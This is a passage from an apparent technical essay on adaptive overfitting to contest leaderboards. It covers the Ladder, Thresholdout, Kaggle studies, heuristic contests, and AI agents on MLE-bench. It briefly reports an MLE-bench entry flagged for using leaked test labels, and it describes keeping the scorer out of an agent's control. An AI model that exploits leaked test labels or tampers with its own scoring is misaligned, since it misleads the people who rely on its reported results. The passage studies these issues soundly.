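Rounding the scores may be simpler, but it has to be coarse to interfere with Blum and Hardt's attack, which works with any rounding error up to $1/\sqrt n$, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels. Kaggle's leaderboard rounded to about five decimal places when they studied it, which would start to interfere with the attack only if the public set had more than ten billion rows.

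Even very coarse rounding is a weak defence. Suppose the leaderboard showed scores only in steps of 3.2 points, with one step at 50%. Only about 2% of random lists would score high enough to round up to the next step, but those lists contain the most information about the labels. By the same calculation as before, a vote among them would still achieve almost two thirds of the original gain. The rounding would also hide one-point improvements from honest entrants, and such improvements are often real when the old and new models make mostly the same mistakes.

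### Reporting only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm hides most scores. It keeps a record of each team's best score. If a new submission beats the record by more than a step size $\eta$, the team sees the new score, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise it sees the old record again.

This removes most of what the boosting attack relies on. Even with a step size of zero, only about seven of 1,000 random lists will set a new record, because each record makes the next one less likely. The attacker therefore has about seven useful lists instead of 500.

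The guarantee follows from counting responses. An error rate between 0 and 1 can fall by $\eta$ at most about $1/\eta$ times. To describe everything a team has seen, it is enough to say when each of these changes occurred and what the new score was, which takes roughly $\log(kn)/\eta$ bits. The possible error from overfitting is then about $\sqrt{\log(kn)/(\eta n)}$, and the step size itself adds another $\eta$. A small step causes more overfitting and a large one hides more progress. The two errors are equal when

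$$\eta\approx\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3},$$

so this is also the order of the total error. It depends only on the logarithm of the number of submissions, however cleverly the entrant chooses them.

The Ladder can achieve this because it only has to give an accurate score for the best submission so far, rather than for every submission, so the limit of about $n^2$ queries doesn't apply. Blum and Hardt suggest that this may also explain why people overfit less than theory allows. Entrants who only check whether their latest model clearly beats their previous best are using an ordinary leaderboard as if it were a Ladder.

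The guarantee is too loose to set error bars in a typical contest. With 1,000 submissions and 4,000 examples, the bound on the error is more than 20 percentage points even with the best step size. Hardt improved the rate from $n^{-1/3}$ to $n^{-2/5}$ by adding random noise to the comparisons and the released scores. He also constructed an attack that substantially biases the original Ladder but not the noisy version. He proved that no method can beat $n^{-1/3}$ if its released scores always stay close to the measured ones.

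For practical use, Blum and Hardt replace the fixed step with the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best, measured on the same rows. This works like a lenient significance test that accepts about 15% of submissions with no real improvement. When they replayed 1,785 submissions to Kaggle's Photo Quality Prediction contest through this version, the top ten barely changed. Ranks 6 and 8 swapped places on the private leaderboard, and three neighbouring entries changed order on the public one. Because the contest had shown little overfitting, the replay is evidence that the Ladder does little harm to honest entrants, while the evidence for its benefit comes from the simulated attack.

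### Small test sets and several leaderboards

The Ladder still shows exactly when a submission becomes the best so far, and with few examples that can be enough to cause overfitting. In *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (2016), Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues considered biomedical contests, which may have data on only a few hundred patients. They simulated a contest with 1,000 input features and 120 samples, divided about equally into training, public and final sets. They shuffled the values to be predicted, so that no feature had any real connection with them.

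Their attacker first submits 1,000 models, each using a single feature, and notes which one caused the last change in the displayed score. The attacker keeps that model's feature, which happens to fit the public set, then submits 999 models that each add one more feature and again notes the last change. After ten such rounds, or almost 10,000 submissions, the mean squared error on the Ladder's leaderboard was about 0.4. The expected error on the final set was about 1, no better than always predicting the average.

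Chaibub Neto and colleagues found that a stricter significance test reduces the overfitting. They also propose a variant called LadderBoot, which adds noise to every displayed score by *bootstrapping*. It draws a new sample of the same size from the public examples, with replacement, and scores the submission on that sample. Averaging over ten such samples left enough noise to make the changes hard to locate, but averaging over 1,000 did not. An attacker can remove the noise by submitting the same model many times and averaging the results, so organisers still need a cap on submissions or a check for duplicates. As a rough illustration, the researchers suggest that an organiser who would normally allow three submissions might allow 30 with the Ladder or 300 with LadderBoot.

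Ladders also give less protection when entrants can see several scores at once. Contests sometimes publish a score for each category of instance next to the total. An entry can then set a record in one category or in some combination of categories, and every record reveals information. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove a worst-case result for users who may weight the categories as they like. The number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows with $\log k$ when the number of categories is fixed, but with $\sqrt k$ once there are about $\log k$ categories, as if the organiser were releasing every score.

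Allouah and Duchi also attacked copies of four public benchmarks for language models. They chose two models and submitted thousands of random rules for deciding which one should answer each question, then a final rule based on a majority vote. In one version, the attacker saw a submission's total score only if it set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw a submission's scores in all categories unless an earlier submission was at least as good in every category and better in one. They counted a *false winner* whenever the final rule beat all genuine models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

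| Feedback | False winners, average of four benchmarks | Range across benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New records for the total only | 48.5% | 0.8% to 76% |
| Scores by category | 95.2% | 88.4% to 100% |

The final rule never came first on the held-out questions. The attacks used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the others, more than any normal contest would allow. Requiring a minimum improvement helped, as the Ladder's design would suggest. On one benchmark, a minimum of half a percentage point reduced false winners from 56% to 8.4% with records for the total, but only from 93.2% to 66.8% with scores by category. An organiser who wants to publish category scores could avoid the problem by publishing them after the deadline.

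### The reusable holdout

Another way to release less information is to use the hidden set only when there is something to correct. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed an algorithm called Thresholdout for analysts who have a training set and want to check their findings on a hidden *holdout* set. For each query, such as the accuracy of a model, it follows these steps:

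1. Compute the average on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04, plus a little random noise, return the training value.
3. Otherwise, return the holdout value with added noise, and subtract one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

An analyst whose model does not overfit learns only that the training value was about right. The noise makes the responses *differentially private*, meaning that changing any single holdout example would hardly affect the probability of any response. An analyst who can't detect individual examples can't tune a model to them. The required holdout size grows with the logarithm of the number of queries and roughly with the square root of the budget, which is the number of queries allowed to reveal overfitting. With $n$ holdout examples, the analyst can therefore make exponentially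 many queries in $n$, as long as fewer than about $n^2$ of them reveal overfitting.

Dwork and colleagues tested this on pure noise, with 10,000 features and 10,000 examples in each of the training and holdout sets. The analyst selected 500 features that correlated with the random labels in the same direction on both sets, and combined them into a classifier. With an ordinary holdout set, the reported accuracy was over 63%, although the true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout, the classifier did not overfit to the holdout set, and the reported accuracy was off by no more than about 0.04. In a second test, with a real signal in 20 features, the analyst still found a good classifier. The settings were less strict than the proof requires, so the experiment supports the method but not the formal guarantee.

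Running a contest this way would be awkward because many modern models score far better on their training data than on new data. Nearly every submission would therefore use up some of the budget, and a leaderboard that stopped returning scores halfway through would be hard to defend. Dwork and colleagues note that the initial estimate need not come from the training set. To save the budget, entrants could state the score they expect, for example from their own validation data or from fresh seeds in a heuristic contest, and the organiser would correct them only if they were clearly wrong. For leaderboards, though, Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) recommends the Ladder, which gives better accuracy.

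### A leaderboard that says only "improved" or "not improved"

Dwork and colleagues also describe a simpler scheme that answers only yes-or-no questions and stops after a fixed number of yeses. This leaves so few possible sequences of answers that one can count them. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, apply this idea to AI agents that do machine-learning research. Their version of the Ladder reports only whether a submission beat the best one so far. In their experiments, agents did about as well with this single bit as with full scores.

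The bound applies to human entrants too. Suppose the organiser allows $T$ submissions and ends the process after $K$ improvements. If the entrant's training data and any random choices are fixed in advance, each submission depends only on the responses so far, so each sequence of responses leads to exactly one model.

Now consider the model that makes the $j$-th improvement. The first submission always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to beat. The other $j-1$ improvements can fall anywhere among the remaining $T-1$ submissions. The number of possible sequences, and therefore of possible models, is at most

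$$N_j=\binom{T-1}{j-1}.$$

One could write down all of these models without ever looking at the hidden set, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to them as it does to lists fixed in advance. If the organiser accepts a probability $\delta_j$ that the score at the $j$-th improvement is off by more than $\varepsilon_j$, then setting $2N_je^{-2n\varepsilon_j^2}=\delta_j$ gives

$$\varepsilon_j=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}.$$

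Bertran and colleagues calculate this limit for 50 submissions, at most seven improvements, 5,000 hidden examples and 95% confidence. They divide the 5% risk equally among the seven improvements, so $\delta_j=0.05/7$. At the first improvement, $N_1=1$ and the error is at most 2.4 percentage points. At the seventh, there are about 14 million possible sequences, but the limit is still only 4.7 points. The table gives the values in between.

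| Improvement | Possible sequences | Largest error, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 49 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 1,176 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 18,424 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 211,876 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 1,906,884 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 13,983,816 | 4.7 |

All seven limits hold at once with 95% confidence. If the first model gets 70% of the hidden examples right and the seventh gets 80%, the seventh is truly better, because the two errors add up to at most 7.1 points.

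The last limit grows slowly with the number of submissions. Allowing 5,000 instead of 50, still with seven improvements, would raise it from 4.7 to 7.1 points. The method therefore suits contests with AI entrants, which can make thousands of submissions. If 1,000 entrants took part and each saw only their own responses, the limit for 50 submissions would be 5.4 points for all of them together. A public leaderboard would break that condition by showing entrants each other's results.

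The number of examples matters much more. The organiser would need about 110,000 examples to guarantee an error of at most one point at the seventh improvement. With only 50 instances, as in some heuristic contests, the limit on the error would be 47% of the range of possible scores, which is too large to be useful. Bertran and colleagues derive a tighter version for accuracy scores far from 50%. For an image classifier with 94% accuracy, it narrows the interval from 4.7 points on either side to 2.5 points below and 2.0 above.

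The organiser must choose $T$ and $K$ before the contest, since choosing them afterwards to get a narrow interval would invalidate the calculation. Stopping after seven improvements also has a drawback, because a careful entrant who improves in small steps could reach that limit early. The responses must also be the entrant's only source of information about the hidden set. An AI model trained on the same examples could do better on them without using any submissions.

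### What submission limits can't control

All of these defences apply only to the organiser's server, and entrants can score open instances on their own computers. If a program runs for two seconds on each of 50 open instances, a 64-core computer can test about 2,300 such programs an hour, while a 30-minute wait between official submissions allows two.

When instances are open, a cap on submissions cannot slow overfitting, and even a Ladder leaderboard that reveals one bit at a time offers no protection. The organiser's remaining protection is a final set of instances that the scorer never uses before the deadline.

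## How much human contestants have overfitted

Human contestants have overfitted far less than is possible. In a study of 120 Kaggle competitions, Roelofs and colleagues found few signs of overfitting, and where they did find some, it usually affected accuracy by less than one percentage point. By comparison, a majority vote over random guesses can inflate a public score on 4,000 binary labels by about 11 percentage points after 1,000 submissions.

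### What 120 Kaggle competitions showed

The study covers classification competitions, in which entrants assign each row to a category. Each competition had at least 1,000 submissions before the deadline and used a scoring rule that at least ten such competitions shared. The 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy allow the closest analysis, because the score and the number of rows are enough to calculate how much the score could vary by chance.

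Roelofs and colleagues first plotted the private accuracy of every submission against its public accuracy. In 33 of the 34 competitions, a straight line through the points ran close to the diagonal, where both scores are equal. The voting competition drew 35,247 submissions, more than any other in this group, and its line stayed close to the diagonal even among the top submissions. A single attacker making that many submissions could have gained more than eight points on a public set of the same size with binary labels.

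Overfitting should be worst among the submissions with the best public scores, so Roelofs and colleagues repeated the comparison for the top 10%. Two of the four largest competitions again showed almost no gap. In the Allstate competition, on insurance purchases, the top submissions did about one point worse on the private set, at accuracies of around 55%. In the speech-recognition challenge, the top submissions did better on the private set by a similar margin.

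Choosing submissions by their public score creates some gap even if nobody has adapted to the public set. At 55% accuracy, a score on Allstate's 59,657 public rows has a standard error of 0.20 points. If all submissions were equally good and independent, luck would add about 0.36 points to the average score of the top 10%. Selection could therefore explain part of the Allstate gap, but probably not all of it.

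### Comparing the gaps with random splits

To see which gaps were too large for chance, Roelofs and colleagues compared them with those from random splits of the test set, which serve as a *null model* of a contest without overfitting. Suppose a submission makes $M$ mistakes on $N$ rows, of which $n_1$ are public. The probability that exactly $x$ of the mistakes land in the public part is

$$\frac{\binom{M}{x}\binom{N-M}{n_1-x}}{\binom{N}{n_1}}.$$

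The submission's *p-value* is the sum of these probabilities over every $x$ that would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction. For a submission with 55% accuracy in the Allstate competition, a gap of half a percentage point has a p-value of about 4%, and a gap of one point about 0.004%.

If the null model were correct, the p-values in a competition would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Among the four largest competitions, the p-values for all submissions were spread roughly evenly only in the voting competition. In the speech and product-image competitions, the p-values were spread roughly evenly for first submissions, which teams made before receiving any feedback. Most other groups of submissions had too many small p-values. In all four competitions, p-values were smallest for the top 10%, larger for all submissions together, and largest for first submissions.

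Adaptive overfitting would produce that order, but the null model does not account for all submissions sharing one split. If many entrants use the same software and make similar mistakes, one slightly lucky split can give thousands of submissions a small p-value at once. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that similar models caused the sudden jumps in their p-value curves.

The Allstate competition did not fit the null model even for first submissions. Part of its gap therefore probably has a cause other than overfitting, such as similar models sharing the same luck or a split that was not quite random.

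### The outliers and the 10,000-example minimum

For each accuracy competition, Roelofs and colleagues also averaged the gap over all submissions. Most averages were between −2 and +2 points, spread about evenly around zero. The five competitions with larger positive gaps all had unusual test sets.

| Competition | What was unusual |
| --- | --- |
| TAU Robot Surface Detection | The public and private rows were not a random split, as the organisers confirmed |
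| Brain recordings (no. 3641) | About 4,000 test rows came from only seven people |
| No. 12681 | The public set had 90 rows |
| No. 12349 | The private set had 209 rows |
| No. 5903 | The private set had 100 rows |

At 85% accuracy, a score on 100 rows has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. Averaging over thousands of submissions does not remove this error, because they are all scored on the same 100 rows. Roelofs and colleagues counted none of the five as adaptive overfitting, partly because the gap shrank among the very best submissions, where adaptation should have widened it.

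They plotted the average gap against the size of the test set and suggested 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting. They based this on 32 competitions and said that a reliable recommendation would need a broader investigation. The 10,000 examples include both public and private rows. If they are split evenly and accuracy is 85%, chance alone gives the gap a standard deviation of 0.7 points, enough to reverse the order of two close entries. A test set of this size also wouldn't stop the majority-vote attack, which works almost as well on 5,000 public labels as on 4,000. The suggested minimum is a rule of thumb for contests whose entrants behave like those on Kaggle.

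### How far the Kaggle result extends

A reviewer of the paper by Roelofs and colleagues proposed a more precise conclusion, that there is strong evidence that overfitting exists and that it is mild. The data fit the claim that it is mild well. The evidence that it exists is weaker, because selection alone would give the top 10% of submissions small p-values. Comparing first submissions with all submissions avoids that problem, since neither group was chosen by score, and the comparison points to some adaptation. But later submissions may resemble each other more than first submissions do, which would produce clusters of small p-values without any adaptation.

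Roelofs and colleagues' treatment of the outliers is harder to accept, because they looked for explanations after seeing which competitions had large gaps. Small test sets are both noisier and easier to overfit, and the paper notes that entrants can more easily work out which rows of a very small test set are public. Noise alone should produce large negative average gaps as often as large positive ones, but all five were positive. Five competitions are too few to settle this, but the other 29 should not reassure an organiser with 200 test rows. Almost all the large gaps were in "in-class" competitions, which may have had less quality control than those with prize money.

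Another reviewer defended the brain-recording competition's decision to put different people in the public and private sets, which the reviewer considered the right test for a model that must work on new people. A random split would have let entrants train and test on recordings from the same people, overstating how well their models would work in practice. In this reviewer's experience, adaptive overfitting is a particular problem when the two sets are similar but come from slightly different sources, and a study that excludes such contests provides little evidence about them.

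Roelofs and colleagues also left out regression contests, in which entrants predict quantities rather than categories. Several of the large gaps described earlier came from such contests, including those on Walmart sales, Nasdaq closing prices and polymers. Distribution shift contributed to at least some of these gaps, so they do not show that regression is more prone to adaptive overfitting than classification. But given these gaps, an organiser of a forecasting contest should not assume that the gap will be less than one point, as it usually is in classification contests.

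The study also questions whether limiting the reuse of test sets makes results more reliable. But every entrant knew that a private set would decide the result, which gave them a reason not to optimize for the public score. Although a competition could receive 35,000 submissions, they came from many teams, and each team saw detailed results only for its own submissions. The data therefore can't show what would happen if the public score decided the winner, or if one entrant made all 35,000 submissions.

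### What later studies add

Bönisch and Losaria covered a wider range of Kaggle contests in 2025, including forecasting. They report an average difference of 5–10% of the range of public scores. This measure is not comparable with the gaps in the 2019 study, although the figure looks much larger. If public accuracies in a contest run from 50% to 90%, a difference of 5–10% is two to four percentage points. A single terrible submission can widen the range and make the same differences look smaller. The calculation also ignores the direction of each difference.

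Two peaks stand out in their results over time, one in late 2021 and one in early 2024. The first comes mainly from the brain-tumour contest, which had a small sample, and the second from the Nasdaq price contest, where the data changed. Roelofs and colleagues found the same two causes behind their outliers.

Outside Kaggle, Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *MS MARCO*, examined a public leaderboard for systems that rank web documents by relevance to a query. The leaderboard has no final deadline, and research groups could submit up to two runs a month, at most one of them with only minor changes. A run's public score was its average over 5,793 queries. Each query counted as 1 if the first relevant document was at the top of the list, 1/2 if it was second, and so on. Every run also had to include results for 45 other queries that did not affect the public score.

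Craswell and colleagues first drew 1,000 random samples from the public queries, with replacement, and ranked the runs on each sample. The leading run came first in 91.2% of the samples and never fell below third. This makes it unlikely that the run led because of a few lucky queries, but it can't rule out overfitting, since all the samples came from the same public queries used for the leaderboard.

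On the 45 hidden queries, the same run ranked between third and sixth on average, depending on the scoring rule and on who had judged the documents. The apparent decline may be due to chance, because with so few queries the random error is about 11 times as large as on the public set. Some rival runs may also have been trained on an earlier year's labels from the judges whose ratings gave this run its lowest ranks. The group behind the leading run had submitted only twice, compared with 12, 11 and 7 times for the three most active groups, so it had little opportunity to adapt to its scores.

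Craswell and colleagues see a remaining risk that groups will overfit by learning from each other. If everyone adopts the methods that did well on the same public queries, a newcomer can overfit to those queries with a first submission. Combining several successful systems can also cause overfitting, because the systems were judged successful by their public scores. Limiting each group's submissions does not prevent this, and only a test on fresh queries would reveal it. A test on the 45 hidden queries could detect only a very large effect.

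### Why people have overfitted so little

Roelofs and colleagues point to theoretical work that may explain their result. Mania and others, for example, suggest that competing models are similar, so chance tends to raise or lower their scores together, and choosing among them inflates the score less.

Overfitting to public data can inflate scores substantially. Suppose an entrant has 1,000 classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 85%, and picks the one that scores highest on the 3,171 public rows of the speech challenge. If the classifiers' mistakes are independent, the chosen one will appear about 2.1 points better than it is. If, for any two classifiers, one is right and the other wrong on only 4% of the rows, the correlation between their scores is about 0.84, and the inflation falls to 0.8 points.

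Kaggle entrants rely on much of the same software. Bönisch and Losaria found that XGBoost, a program that builds predictions from many decision trees, dominated competition code from 2015 to 2017, and that a similar program called LightGBM then replaced it. But similarity between entries mainly reduces the chance that one gets a high public score by luck. It protects less against overfitting when entrants deliberately tune a quantity that the public score measures well, as they did with the sales multipliers in the M5 competition.

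The number of classes may also help explain why there was so little overfitting. Feldman and Hardt showed that an attacker learns less from an accuracy score when each row could have many different labels. This may have limited overfitting in contests with many categories, but it can't be the main reason for the Kaggle result. The largest group in the study, with 40 competitions, used a score called AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones. Such contests normally have only two classes, and most of them showed little overfitting too.

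The behaviour of entrants probably matters more. The worst-case theory assumes an opponent who remembers every score and combines them to reconstruct the labels. Zrnic and Hardt have studied "natural analysts" as an alternative to this opponent. The majority-vote attack combines hundreds of submissions into a final answer, and many of them are useless as models. An ordinary entrant has no reason to make those submissions and may, as Blum and Hardt suggested, use the leaderboard only to check whether a new model beats the previous best.

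Entrants can also ignore the public score when they have better evidence. According to Bönisch and Losaria, models in the M5 competition that relied on cross-validation without multipliers held up better on the final data. Cross-validation needs only the training data, so its score doesn't depend on the leaderboard.

None of these explanations guarantees that entrants in a new contest will avoid overfitting. An entrant who adjusts predictions by probing the leaderboard, as the winners of the polymer contest did, is closer to the adversary in the theory. Bertran, Roth and Wu offer another explanation, which does not depend on whether the entrant is human. They argue that a model with a very short description has little room to overfit.

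### Rank changes in heuristic contests

No one seems to have published a systematic study, in Japanese or English, of how ranks change between the provisional and final standings of long AtCoder contests. AtCoder releases some of the data such a study would need. For AHC025, a contest of just over eight days, AtCoder (2023) published official detailed standings alongside the system test. AtCoder's rules made entrants wait at least 30 minutes between submissions, so each could submit about 400 times.

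Older contests on Topcoder, an American platform, offer a rough substitute. Its long optimisation contests, like AtCoder's, gave entrants a provisional score during the contest and a final score afterwards. The unofficial archive competitiveprogramming.info lists both scores for a contest with 42 entrants. The table shows the top ten by provisional score.

| Provisional rank | Provisional score | Final score | Final rank |
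| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 724,064 | 419,728 | 23 |
| 2 | 704,836 | 713,012 | 1 |
| 3 | 698,080 | 705,683 | 2 |
| 4 | 696,407 | 690,892 | 4 |
| 5 | 692,632 | 691,578 | 3 |
| 6 | 686,293 | 682,320 | 6 |
| 7 | 683,954 | 667,863 | 8 |
| 8 | 682,935 | 687,925 | 5 |
| 9 | 671,410 | 0 | 29 (shared) |
| 10 | 667,689 | 680,259 | 7 |

Of the 30 entrants with a provisional score above zero, four, including the leader, lost more than 40% of that score in the final test, and two of those four fell to zero. Among the other 26, the median change was only 1.3%, with 16 scoring higher and 10 lower. Widespread overfitting would have lowered most of their scores. However, if the contest scored entrants relative to each other, the leader's drop would have raised the others' final scores and could have hidden a small loss.

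The small changes were enough to reorder the top group because the entrants in second to eighth place were within about 3% of each other. The collapses need a different explanation, since tuning to lucky instances might lower a score by a few per cent, but a loss of 42% suggests a program that failed on many of the new inputs. Inexperience is an unlikely cause, because the provisional leader, Przemysław Dębiak (Psyho), had the highest rating in the field. He later won the AtCoder World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic, finishing about 9.5% ahead of an OpenAI model (GovTech, *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?*, 2025).

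Final tests do not always change the order of the leaders. In two other Topcoder contests in the archive, the nine best final entries had been in the same order before the final test. According to scores on competitiveprogramming.info, most of the nine in one contest were more than 1% apart, so small changes had little effect, while eight leading entries in the other were within 0.7% of each other. None of those eight scores moved by more than 0.04%, and seven of them fell together, which kept the entries in order. These comparisons leave out anyone who dropped from the provisional top nine to a much lower place, so they can't show how often that happens.

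### When the final test runs more slowly

A final score can also fall because the program runs on a slower computer. Kaggle's standard format avoids this because the server scores a fixed file of predictions. In a heuristic contest, the organiser runs the program again, and many programs keep improving their answer until just before the time limit. On a slower computer, these programs complete fewer steps and give a slightly worse answer. A program that performs a fixed number of steps may exceed the limit and score nothing on that instance.

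In AHC003, AtCoder reported that most submissions ran a few per cent slower in the system test than in the provisional one, and some exceeded the time limit. This was mainly because the system test ran many programs at once, which put a heavier load on the machines. The machines were also not completely identical. AtCoder retested the submissions that had run out of time, but warned entrants that it would not do so again. It advised them to leave a safety margin or have their programs measure the time and stop.

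The problem was more serious in a later contest on moving containers with cranes, where some programs took over 40% longer on some inputs of the system test. AtCoder had told entrants to expect a small slowdown. Because this one was much larger and affected entries unevenly, AtCoder judged the results unfair and repeated the test.

An organiser can check whether slower machines lowered the system-test scores by rerunning the final programs on the provisional inputs under the same load as the system test. If a program scores lower on those inputs than it did before, the slower machines caused that part of its drop, and only the rest can come from the new instances.

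## How much AI agents overfit in machine-learning competitions

An AI agent in a machine-learning competition can test models for days without submitting anything, by scoring them on labelled training data it has set aside as *validation data*. The result therefore depends on how well the agent builds its validation data and how much it relies on the scores. Most of the evidence comes from *MLE-bench*, a test for AI agents that Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) built from 75 past Kaggle competitions.

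### How MLE-bench works

Kaggle does not provide its hidden test sets, so for each competition MLE-bench splits the public training data into a smaller training set and a new test set. The agent receives the training set with labels and the test inputs without them. It normally works alone for 24 hours and then submits one file of predictions. A script scores the file and compares the result with the competition's original leaderboard. The main measure is the *medal rate*, the share of competitions in which the agent's score would have earned at least a bronze medal. A bronze medal requires a place in the top 10% of a competition with 1,000 or more teams, or in the top 40% of one with fewer than 250.

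The agent's score on its own validation data serves as the public score, and its score on the hidden test set is the final score. The medal rate depends only on the final score, so it doesn't show how far apart the two scores were.

The new test sets also differ from the original ones because they come from the same data as the training sets, which can remove a distribution shift that human entrants had to deal with. In the speech-recognition challenge, for example, the script doesn't keep the speakers in the test set separate from those in the training set, according to *MLE-bench*'s list of known issues. The list also names four competitions in which the files given to agents reveal the answers. In one, where the task is to predict whether requests for free pizza succeed, a field naming the giver reveals the outcome.

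In 2024, the best system that Chan and colleagues tested had a medal rate of 16.9%. In November 2026, *Pro² Agent*, by Chen, Peng and colleagues, reported 70.7% in 24 hours, equal to the best earlier result on its list, and 76.0% in 48 hours. These rates come from single runs that won 53 and 57 medals. The agent in *ScienceFlow* (2026), by a team at Huawei, won 54, 53 and 51 medals in three 24-hour runs, an average medal rate of 70.2%. Because results vary this much between runs, a lead of one or two medals in a single run is weak evidence that one system is better than another.

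The official leaderboard lists a higher 24-hour result, 77.8% for a system called Disarray in February 2026, but marks it as having used leaked test labels. Chen and colleagues exclude entries that used feedback from the test set.

Some studies give such feedback on purpose. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), the agent received a score for its predictions after every attempt, and the study counts the best score of each run. In *Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026), the grades were visible between rounds of development and influenced later work. Both studies used the test set as a public set and had no final set, so their scores are not comparable with those above. *Evolutionary Ensemble Search* also points out that a medal on MLE-bench is not equivalent to a medal in a live Kaggle competition. A live competition would give the agent a public leaderboard to learn from, but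 no published winning solutions.

### What agents lose by trusting validation scores

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that write many candidate solutions and submit one. It compared choosing the final entry by validation score with choosing it by test score, which isn't possible in a real contest. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a later Meta paper by several of the same researchers, reports that choosing by test score raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points.

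That is large compared with the gain from better search. Toledo and colleagues' best combination of search method and editing steps raised the medal rate from 39.6% to 47.7% on MLE-bench Lite, the 22 simplest competitions in MLE-bench.

Only part of the 9 to 13 points comes from overfitting, however. An agent that used its validation data only once would still sometimes pick the second-best candidate, because the scores are noisy. Choosing by test score also benefits from luck on the test set. Suppose an agent has 100 equally good, independent classifiers with 85% accuracy, and the test set has 2,000 rows. The classifier with the best test score will appear about 2.0 points better than it is, or 0.6 points if the errors in the scores have a correlation of 0.9. The 9 to 13 points are therefore an upper limit on what better selection could gain from these candidates, and no real method could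 reach it.

Medal rates can also turn tiny differences into large ones. *MLE-World* (2026) gives the example of a competition on recognising cacti in aerial photographs, in which 150 teams share a perfect score of 1. A submission that scored 0.99996 ranked above 87.7% of the field and won no medal. For this reason, Hambardzumyan and colleagues mainly use the *percentile rank*. For an entry in place $R$ among $N$, it is

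$$100\cdot\frac{N-R}{N-1},$$

so the winner gets 100 and the last entry gets 0.

### Taking the scorer away from the agent

In many earlier systems, the agent wrote its own validation code and reported its own scores. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe several ways this can mislead the search. Each candidate may use a different random split of the data, so some get lucky scores. The same data guide both the search and the final choice. The validation code can also contain mistakes.

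One such mistake occurred in a competition on predicting which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. The agent's code stored the correct outcomes as text but configured the scoring function for numbers. The function then returned an error of zero for any predictions. A search that selects candidates by this score will treat the faulty one as perfect and never replace it.

AIRA2, the agent that Hambardzumyan and colleagues built, has a protocol designed to prevent these problems:

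1. Before the search, a program splits the labelled data at random into 80% for training, 10% for a *search set* and 10% for a *selection set*. Every candidate and every run uses the same split.
2. The agent trains models on the 80% and never sees the labels of the other two sets.
3. A program outside the agent's control scores each candidate on the search set and tells the agent only the result.
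4. When the search ends, the program chooses the candidate with the best score on the selection set and submits its predictions for the hidden test set.

The researchers tested AIRA2 on 30 MLE-bench competitions, with three 72-hour runs on each. Eight copies of the agent worked in parallel, using Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro model. In a second version, the agents made their own validation splits and reported their own scores, as in earlier systems.

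| | Percentile rank, 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours | Medal rate, 24 hours | Gold medals, 24 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the protocol | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 | 57.8% | 32.2% |
| Without it | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 | 46.5% | 30.7% |

With the protocol, the agents kept improving for three days. Without it, they made no progress after the first day.

The size of the benefit is less certain. The rows differ by 15.0 points at 24 hours and 19.7 points at 72 hours, but the text of the paper gives 13.0 and 18.4. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but some competitions may have had extra runs, which would make an average over runs differ from an average over competitions. All nine medal rates for the version without the protocol match whole numbers of medals in 101 runs, whereas three runs on each of 30 competitions would make 90. If the two versions are treated as independent,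 the benefit is between 2.4 and 3.6 standard errors, depending on which figures are right, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Was it noise or memorization?

Earlier researchers found that agents' test results got worse when the search ran too long, and blamed overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that the cause was noisy evaluation. They saw the same decline when agents reported their own scores, but it disappeared under the protocol. Test results kept improving even when the final entry was chosen by search-set score, though they should have worsened over time if the agents had been memorizing the search set. Choosing by the untouched selection set was only marginally better. Choosing by test score would have added only about four percentile points.

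The results for individual competitions fit this account. Between 24 and 72 hours, the average percentile rank under the protocol rose in 24 of the 30 competitions, stayed at 100 in four, and fell by about two points in each of the other two.

Without the protocol, the agents won almost as many gold medals, but their average rank was 15 points lower. If every run had overfit slightly, the agents should have lost gold medals first, because the top scores are often close together. The drop in average rank must therefore come mostly from runs that ended far down the leaderboard, which also fits the explanation that a bug or a very lucky split sometimes led the agents to pick a bad candidate.

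But the experiment can't rule out memorization in the earlier systems, because the version without the protocol lacked four safeguards at once: a fixed split, hidden labels, an outside scorer and a separate selection set. The researchers tested only the selection set on its own, and it made little difference. The benefit must come mainly from the other three, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Hiding the labels also made memorization harder, so the absence of a decline under the protocol doesn't show what caused the decline without it.

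Rising test results do not rule out overfitting either. If an agent's search-set scores rise faster than its test scores, the gap between them grows even though both improve. Plotting that gap over time would be a more direct test. The decline is also hard to see in the averages. For the version without the protocol, the average went from 56.8 to 56.3, with standard errors of more than four points, while the medal rate rose from 46.5% to 47.5%.

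The word "noise" may also understate the problem. Keeping a candidate because of a lucky split is selection inflation, and a scoring function that always returns zero is a scorer defect. Either can lose an entrant a medal, as memorization can, but both are easier to remedy. An entrant can keep the split fixed and move the scorer out of the agent's reach without shortening the search.

Responding to scores was worth the risk of overfitting in these experiments. In another version of AIRA2, the eight workers used the same protocol but made each attempt without learning from earlier candidates. Its percentile rank levelled off at 65.2 after 72 hours, compared with 76.0 for the full system.

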